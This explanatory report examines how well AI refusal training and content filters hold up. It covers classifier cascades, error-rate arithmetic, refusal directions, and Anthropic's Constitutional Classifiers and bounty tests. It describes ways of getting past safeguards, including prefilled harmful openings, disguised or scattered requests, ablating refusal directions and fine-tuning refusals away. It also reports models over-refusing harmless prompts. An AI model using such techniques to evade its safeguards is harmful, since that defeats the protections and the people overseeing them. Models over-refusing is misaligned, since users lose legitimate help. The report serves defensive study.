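# How durable are AI models' trained refusals and output filters in large-scale deployment?

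## What are refusals and filters, and what would it mean for them to last?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to write replies to users. The same model that helps a nurse interpret a lab result could help someone else culture a pathogen, so developers try to keep their models from giving certain kinds of help, mainly through refusal training and filters. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that its developer considers harmful. A filter, also called a classifier, is a separate and usually smaller AI system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked.

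OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use both refusals and filters on their strongest public models. Each company is also its chatbot's operator, the company that runs a model for users. Many other operators build products on a model that someone else made.

### The path of a request

Suppose a graduate student asks a chatbot for help with a respiratory virus experiment that keeps failing. The question is dual use, meaning the answer could help someone do legitimate research or try to make a weapon. Before any software reads the question, the operator knows something about the student from the account, such as past activity and perhaps a verified identity.

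A filter then checks the request. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, filters check every request and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter, which engineers call a cascade. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity, and passes flagged conversations to a slower model that assesses how dangerous the content is.

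If the request gets through, the model may answer, refuse, or answer in part, for instance by explaining the biology while leaving out the laboratory steps. That choice comes from the model's training, not from an outside program, and a refusal is text the model writes, like any other response.

Another check covers the answer, often while the model is still writing. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. When that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Some filters assess the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of advice on food flavourings, which is harmless unless the request used "food flavourings" as code for chemical reagents.

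The student then receives an answer, a refusal or a notice that the system has blocked the exchange. On Fable there is often a fallback, in which a less capable Claude model answers the blocked request under its own name.

The operator may also review conversations later. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions, then searches the summaries for misuse that is visible only across many interactions. OpenAI can put a suspicious account under closer monitoring or stricter blocking, invite its owner to apply for vetted access, or ban it.

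The check on the request, the model's own response and the check on the answer are model-level safeguards because they act on the text going into and out of one model. Identity checks, account monitoring, later review of logs and limits on the tools a model may use are system-level safeguards because they act outside that exchange. A filter counts as model-level, even though it is separate from the model and an operator can replace it without retraining anything, because it evaluates only the exchange and has no independent information about who is asking. OpenAI instead calls its filters "system-level" and reserves "model-level" for trained behaviour, so the refusal scores in its system cards usually exclude the filters.

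The two levels can also work together. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. It loosens refusals in a similar way for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (working code that demonstrates a security flaw), and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders.

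### Errors and costs

Every operator trades off how many harmful requests or answers get through (false negatives), how many harmless requests the safeguards stop (false positives), and how much computing and delay the checks add.

An invented example of 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, shows how to compute the rates. Each request is sorted into one of four outcomes. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) uses the same four outcomes in a real experiment.

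| Outcome | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter blocked the request | 120 | 60 |
| Model refused | 50 | 116 |
| Filter blocked the answer | 14 | 20 |
| User received an answer | 16 | 9,604 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

- False negative rate: harmful requests answered, divided by all harmful requests. Here 16 ÷ 200 = 8%.
- False positive rate: harmless requests refused or blocked, divided by all harmless requests. Here (60 + 116 + 20) ÷ 9,800 = 2%.
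- Attack success rate: attempts that obtained the harmful answer sought, divided by all attempts. If each harmful request counts as one attempt, and 12 of the 16 answers contained the help requested, this is 12 ÷ 200 = 6%.

The attack success rate is lower than the false negative rate here because some answers to harmful requests are useless or safe. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study, one author read 40 answers that the automatic count had recorded as failures and found that six were safe.

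Rates also depend on which part of the path an evaluator measures. In the table, the first filter alone misses 80 of 200 harmful requests, or 40%, while the whole path misses 8%. Extra layers reduce misses this much only if they fail on different requests, which is why OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. In its tests with repeated attacks, OpenAI therefore counts the model as having resisted only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt.

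The safeguards in the table stop most harmful requests and have a false positive rate of only 2%. They still stop more harmless requests (196) than harmful ones (184), because harmless requests are so much more common. On a real service, harmful requests are likely to be far rarer than one in fifty, which would make the imbalance worse.

Operators can move errors from one column to the other by making a filter stricter or more lenient. Cognetti and Krishnamachari put Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement, in front of a small language model. They tested 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones:

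- Without a filter, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and failed to answer 1.2% of the harmless ones.
- When Jev blocked every prompt that it scored at 50% or more, those figures became 2.4% and 10.8%.
- When Jev blocked only the highest-scoring prompts and checked the answers to the uncertain ones, the figures were 5.6% and 4.0%, at the price of an extra check on 8.1% of all prompts.

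The language model was tiny by current standards and the prompts were undisguised standard test questions, so the percentages will not apply to a commercial chatbot.

The same trade-off appears in commercial systems, though. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether OpenAI's safeguarded models refused harmful biology requests and allowed benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, but it allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. Anthropic explicitly accepts this trade-off by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones.

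Computing costs limit how much an operator can reduce this trade-off by adding better checks. Anthropic's filters must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes that using a language model as a filter costs more and adds more delay as the volume of text grows, and that a smaller filter is cheaper but may be less accurate.

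### Who the adversaries are

An error rate means little without some idea of who is causing the errors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers state which threat actors their safeguards should stop.

Many people who try to get round a safeguard are just curious. They may copy a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and lose interest when it fails. Criminals have more reason to persist, and they want a method that works repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists cybercrime operations among the actors the company plans for, along with mid-tier nation states, cyberterrorist groups and moderately skilled individuals who attack many poorly defended targets. In biology, the company considers lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders.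 A state programme with its own virologists could put the most effort into breaking a chatbot's safeguards, though it probably needs the chatbot least.

Biological, chemical and cyber misuse get the strongest protection, partly because the worst outcomes would be so damaging. Anthropic cites bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks as the harms that its safeguards on Fable should prevent. These areas also get more protection because a model could supply skills that attackers lack. OpenAI worries that a model could let a novice produce a known pathogen, or relieve the shortage of technical expertise that now limits attacks on industrial control systems and banks.

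These harms also take many steps, which gives safeguards more chances to interrupt them. OpenAI is less concerned about one bad answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because someone trying to make a bioweapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. It estimates that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn has to put a lot of work into every one. A universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, is more dangerous, and OpenAI directs much of its testing at finding such jailbreaks.

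Strong protection burdens people who work in these fields the most. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, use many of the same techniques as criminals. According to Anthropic, the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A filter that processes only text cannot verify either, so it must rely on inference or the user's word.

### Five ways to stop working

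A safeguard can fail to last in five ways, and evidence about one of them is often no evidence about the others.

Attackers can learn to beat a safeguard that hasn't changed, as knowledge of its weaknesses grows and spreads. For this reason, the AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly, even those that were strong enough at launch. The relevant evidence comes from red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to break a safeguard. It is most useful when the testers report how long they worked and what access they had. Replaying old jailbreaks tests only whether the developer has fixed them.

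Someone can also alter the model. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can undo refusals quickly, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and change their parameters, and a filter on the developer's servers doesn't cover copies on other computers. Testers have to modify the model and measure it again to learn how well refusals survive, because jailbreak tests on the original don't measure the effect of changing it.

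Heavy use exposes failures that were there from the start. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it write new replies in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy before any filter acted. At that rate, a billion turns would contain about 86,000 violations, even if attackers learned nothing new. Estimating such rates takes large samples of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers look for the hardest cases, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a failure occurs in normal use.

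The operator can loosen the safeguard. In August 2026 Anthropic retuned the biology filters on Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable, and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). The company presented the change as a reduction in false positives, but the drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the filter also became more lenient towards dangerous requests, which would reduce protection. Finding out requires measuring how often the filter flags harmless requests and how often it misses dangerous ones, before and after the change, on the same set of requests.

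Finally, a protection can become inadequate as models become more capable. Irregular, a security company, gave OpenAI's models 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, solved 34 of them, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved 86. If a filter had the same false negative rate on both models, the help it let through from the newer one would be far more dangerous. Testing the filter alone wouldn't reveal this change, so developers also have to measure what the model can do once a request gets past it. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra after concluding that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework.

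## How is a model trained to refuse, and how deep does the training go?

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, but not to refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave 330 harmful instructions to two models that had only been pretrained, Meta's Llama-2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. ("7B" means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.) Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma 85.4%. In the versions that Meta and Google then trained for safety, the rates were 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma.

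That change comes from a second round of training. Developers have used several methods for it, often in combination. The methods differ in the data they use and in what they reward.

### From example refusals to partial answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on example refusals. Developers collect requests, pair each one with the reply they want, and adjust the model to make those replies more likely. This training only rewards imitation and doesn't score the model's own attempts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used a typical small data set of 4,000 safety-related prompts, plus 16,000 harmless ones to keep the model useful.

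Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's comparisons of replies instead of on example answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and chose the better reply, while others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The team trained a separate preference model to predict these choices and used its score as the reward for training the chatbot. Preference models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, so the team trained on both kinds together.

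Training a model to refuse using human feedback takes tens of thousands of judgements, and the model learns the raters' habits. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation.

Anthropic's next method replaced human judgements of harm with AI judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model then criticised each reply against a written principle, picked at random from about ten, and rewrote the reply. The researchers repeated this several times and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. In a second stage, the new model produced pairs of replies, and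 an AI rater picked the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on those choices and on human ratings of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for further training.

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the AI rater a lot of discretion. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI's policy down into statements that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it contains a short apology, that it declines the request, or that it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

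total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number describing the answer, usually one of those probabilities. Each w is a weight, and the researchers fit the weights so that better answers outrank worse ones. If the policy calls for a refusal, a brief, polite refusal gets the highest reward, a lecture gets less, and compliance gets the least. The method needed only 518 hand-labelled answers. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, it scored 97.1, while a model trained with human feedback scored 91.7. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, which suggests that on this measure the human-feedback model lost more through needless refusals than it gained in safety. OpenAI has used the method since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*.

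In all of these methods the written policy shapes the examples or the ratings, but the model never sees its text and has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way of teaching the policy directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer:

1. Developers train a reasoning model for helpfulness, with no safety data.
2. They add the relevant policy text to each safety-related prompt and record the model's reasoning and answer.
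3. They remove the policy text and fine-tune the model on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy unprompted.
4. They apply reinforcement learning, with rewards from another model that can read the policy.

No human writes the answers. In one published example, OpenAI's o1 model received a request in a simple cipher with instructions meant to hide its content. In its reasoning, the model decoded the request and worked through the policy, and it then refused. The data set can be small. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the approach, uses about 1,000 examples and policies for eight categories of harm.

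OpenAI next changed what counts as a good answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic compound, one phrased like an engineering exercise and one that sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second. Training had taught it to judge the request, so the wording mattered more than the content of the answer.

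OpenAI trained GPT-5 by evaluating its answers. Example data taught the model to give a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for compliance with the safety policy, and the reward was the product of the two. To illustrate with invented numbers, a complete set of dangerous instructions that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for compliance gets a reward of 0. A curt refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1, while a safe overview that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. A refusal that offers useful alternatives can also get a high reward, because the alternatives count as helpful.

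On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also more capable than o3, so Yuan and colleagues trained a second pair of models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, GPT-5's safety training method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also milder than o3's. On biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

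### What refusal looks like inside a model

A model can refuse reliably in tests while the training has changed very little of its behaviour. Qi and colleagues found evidence of this by comparing safety-trained models with the pretrained models they were built from. They gave both versions harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, and measured how differently the two predicted each token of the answer. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

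The first few tokens of a reply strongly affect whether the model refuses. The safety-trained Llama-2 began its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When researchers made the version without safety training start with "I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4%, and a longer refusal opening reduced it to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

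The effect also works in reverse. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that start. Training can bring the product close to zero by making only the first token unlikely. But once a harmful answer has begun, little stops the model from continuing it. When the researchers gave the safety-trained Llama-2 the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

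Ordinary training does little to fix this, because the model rarely practices recovering after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own answers, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never has a harmful opening to recover from. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, also describes the effects of safety training as concentrated in the early positions of an answer, with later positions barely changed from the pretrained model.

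Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's internal activity. As a model processes a token, each layer represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. A *direction* in that space, like north-east on the map, is a change in which some numbers go up and others go down in fixed proportions. Researchers can measure how far a model's activity lies along a direction, push it further along, or remove the part of the activity that lies along it.

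Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction linked to refusal in the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between the models' average activity on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing a test set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one to list the health benefits of yoga, which a model declined because it could be dangerous. Both experiments required access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

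The single refusal direction from 2024 turned out to be a simplification. Later work that Nguyen and colleagues review describes refusal as a cone containing several independent directions, with the 2024 direction along its axis.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the signal for refusing is also distinct from the signal for harm. At the end of the user's instruction, the model's internal activity clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer. At the end of the whole input, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction, the activity clustered by whether the model would refuse.

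To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were distinct, the researchers asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Pushing the models' activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, though in ordinary use the same push made the models refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal enough that the model complied, even though the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

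The gap between recognising harm and refusing also appears outside deliberate attacks. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes failures in languages with little training text to this gap. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the link between recognition and refusal also varies by topic. For each of 11 categories of harm, they isolated the component that a general harm signal does not capture and added it to harmless requests. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the component for hate and harassment raised the share of requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of them. The component for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points but produced refusals 7.1% of the time.

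### Three training methods compared

If refusals are weak because of how developers train them, another method might make them more durable. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by training three pretrained models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B, with each of three methods. The first trained the model to imitate example answers. The second added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. The third, preference training, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

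They then measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and to 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which covers direct requests and six kinds of attack. They also counted refusals of 250 harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak: harmful answers | StrongREJECT: harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
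|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, pretrained only | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, pretrained only | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, pretrained only | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
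| Qwen, imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Preference training stopped the most attacks in every model, but it also made all three refuse about a third of the harmless prompts. Reasoning stopped nearly as many attacks on StrongREJECT and left Gemma refusing almost no harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, it did little better than imitation, and no better in Qwen.

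The researchers also looked at how each model computed its refusals. No method produced all three properties they wanted: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that can be strengthened without damaging the model's general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted changes.

Llama showed the clearest loss of ability. Pushing its imitation-trained version towards refusal reduced its score on general knowledge questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a stronger push reduced it to zero. Gemma's scores held steady under similar pushes, and its preference-trained version spread refusal evenly across components. However, that version refused too many harmless requests, and it refused more when the researchers adjusted a single component to correct this. Gemma's reasoning-trained version was the easiest to correct. A push at the layers where the refusal signal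 was strongest cut the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points. But its refusals depended disproportionately on a few components, and writing out the reasoning made each answer require more computation.

These results don't establish that the three properties are incompatible. The study tested only three methods, on models of eight or nine billion parameters, and left out the kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic use, in which a model is rewarded for new answers it generates during training. Preference training also needed a different data set, of 11,179 prompts, so its lower attack success rates may be partly due to the data.

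### Why refusals might be brittle, and whether larger models differ

Each of these findings suggests a way for refusals to fail. If safety training mainly controls the opening of an answer, anything that changes the opening can undo that training. If refusals on many topics share one internal signal, weakening that signal affects all of them. And if the harm signal is separate from the refusal signal, a model that gets better at recognizing harm won't necessarily refuse more often.

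The evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them small. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In Bai and colleagues' early work on human feedback, safety training lowered small models' scores on many tests but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell models far more capable than any of the open-weight models studied.

Reasoning could also change how refusal works. A reasoning model writes a long passage before it answers, which gives it a chance to identify a disguised request first. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. Nguyen and colleagues found that in Llama and Qwen, imitation and preference training produced a refusal signal that peaked in particular layers, while reasoning produced one that rose gradually through the network.

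But learning to reason about a policy doesn't remove a model's old behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on policy reasoning written by stronger models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, though the same student would often answer the same prompt safely on another try. Unsafe answers were internally closer to the original model, before its safety training. When the researchers had each student write eight answers and kept the one that least resembled the original model's behaviour, attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets. This selection also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test. The students were small and copied another model's reasoning, so a large model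 trained on its own reasoning may retain less of its earlier behaviour.

Training can also target the weakness directly. Qi and colleagues retrained the safety-trained Llama-2 on 256 examples they had made, in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, along with ordinary harmless requests. The success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5% for an attack that starts the model 40 tokens into a harmful answer, from 36.5% to 18.4% for one that uses automated search to find text that defeats refusals, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for one that varies the model's settings and samples repeatedly. Scores on tests of general ability barely changed. *HARC* (2026) addresses the gap between recognising harm and refusing by fine-tuning a model to link the two directions, both in the prompt and throughout the answer. It reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

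Refusals are shallow at least partly because of the training data, and developers can deepen them with modest effort. But automated search for adversarial prompts still got past the retrained Llama-2's refusals almost one time in five, and fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed them.

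## How do filters work, and what does it cost to run them on all traffic?

A persistent attacker can still get past the refusals a model learns in safety training, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run separate filters on their models' traffic. A refusal takes little computing beyond the reply itself, but a filter has to process every exchange, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the design, cost and failures of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers.

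### From written rules to a trained filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to block universal jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks partly because a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and so needs a method that works reliably.

Their filters are based on a constitution, a list of plain-language rules. Constitutional AI used such a list to judge a chatbot's replies, but here it defines which topics to block and which to allow. The chemical weapons version blocks help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly restricted chemicals. It allows school chemistry, cooking and the properties of cleaning products. The allowed topics also include unrelated crimes such as counterfeiting money, because other safeguards deal with those.

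The researchers turned the rules into a filter in five steps:

1. A model with no refusal training writes requests on every topic in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
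5. The researchers fine-tune language models on all this text, plus a pool of ordinary harmless requests, to tell the two kinds apart.

When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of variation made the filters more accurate.

The 2025 system has one filter for requests and another for answers. The request filter judges the whole input once. After every token, the answer filter estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

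An answer filter also has to act early, because an operator can't take back text that a user has already seen. To test this, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each one off where the answer filter would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or about 1.2%, the part the user would have seen was already harmful.

### What the 2025 filters achieved

The first prototype was very hard to break, but it refused too much traffic to be sold as a product. In a bounty programme that paid up to $15,000 per report, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic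 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

The team then built a more practical version and tested it on chemical weapons, using synthetic jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions. With its trained refusals alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the attempts. With the filters, the rate fell to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The 86% is not typical of jailbreaks in general, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training.

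The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The figure applies only to the chemical weapons rules. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method with the broader rules from the bounty programme, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

Running the filters raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to an estimate based on Anthropic's list prices. The researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and priced the tokens that the filters and the guarded model would process. Almost all of the added cost came from checking requests, because inputs were about 32 times as long as outputs. The researchers assumed that the answer filter runs once on each finished answer instead of after every token.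 List prices may also differ from Anthropic's actual computing costs.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try for a week to get the improved system to answer eight questions on chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the demonstration favoured attackers, because they learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and because the company didn't repair weaknesses during the week, which it could do in a real service.

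### Judging the request and the answer together

Further testing in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers could get past the filters because one checked only the request and the other only the answer. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the request filter missed it. Others got the model to answer in disguised language, which the answer filter couldn't interpret without the request.

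These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that impair the model less.

The researchers replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It checks the request when it arrives, then checks the whole exchange repeatedly as the answer grows. They used the existing request filter for this, without special training, because it also worked well on complete exchanges. However, it was larger than the old answer filter, so running it on answers as well as requests increased the cost of filtering by 50%.

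### The arithmetic of a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues reduced that cost with a cascade of two exchange classifiers, a small one followed by a larger one. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, e is the share of exchanges that it escalates, and c₂ is the cost of the second stage.

Suppose that running the second stage on one exchange costs 1. The small classifier cost about a third as much and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that. Escalating less traffic can't bring the average below 0.33, so saving much more requires a cheaper first stage. If the first stage is nearly free and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

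The second stage receives only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can't catch an attack the first stage misses. A first-stage false positive uses some extra computing, but the user doesn't notice unless the second stage also flags the exchange. The first stage should therefore flag too much rather than too little, and the researchers set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal red-teaming.

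The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from a newer second-stage model and faster software, which by themselves cut costs threefold. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, less than the 2.3 the formula predicts. The formula assumes that every exchange costs the same to check, so it overstates the saving if suspicious exchanges are longer than average.

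### A probe inside the model

For a first stage that adds almost no computation, the researchers used a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. The model already computes that activity to write its answer, so the probe only has to multiply the resulting numbers by a set of weights and add them up. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with four billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

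A single token can produce a high score by accident, so the probe averages its scores over recent tokens:

zₜ = (1/M) × Σₖ (W·ψₜ₋ₖ + b), for k = 0, 1, …, M − 1

- zₜ is the smoothed score at token t. Positive scores mean that the exchange is more likely harmful than not.
- ψₜ₋ₖ is the list of numbers that describes the model's internal activity k tokens earlier, taken from all its layers.
- W is a list of learned weights, one for each of those numbers. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.
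- b is a learned constant that moves all scores up or down.
- M is the number of tokens in the average. Cunningham and colleagues used 16, and both much shorter and much longer windows worked less well.

In live use the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

Training the probe is harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the training would penalise the probe for giving those sentences low scores, even though the low scores are correct. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

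L = Σₜ wₜ × ℓ(y, σ(zₜ)), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

- L is the loss, the total penalty that training tries to reduce.
- y is the label, 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one.
- σ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1, using σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).
- ℓ is the penalty at one token. It equals −log σ(zₜ) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − σ(zₜ)) if it is harmless, so it is largest when the probe is confident and wrong.
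- wₜ is the weight of token t. The weights in an exchange add up to 1.
- τ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers used 1, and a very large value would make all weights nearly equal.
- Both sums run over every token from the Mth to the last, and s is just a second label for those positions.

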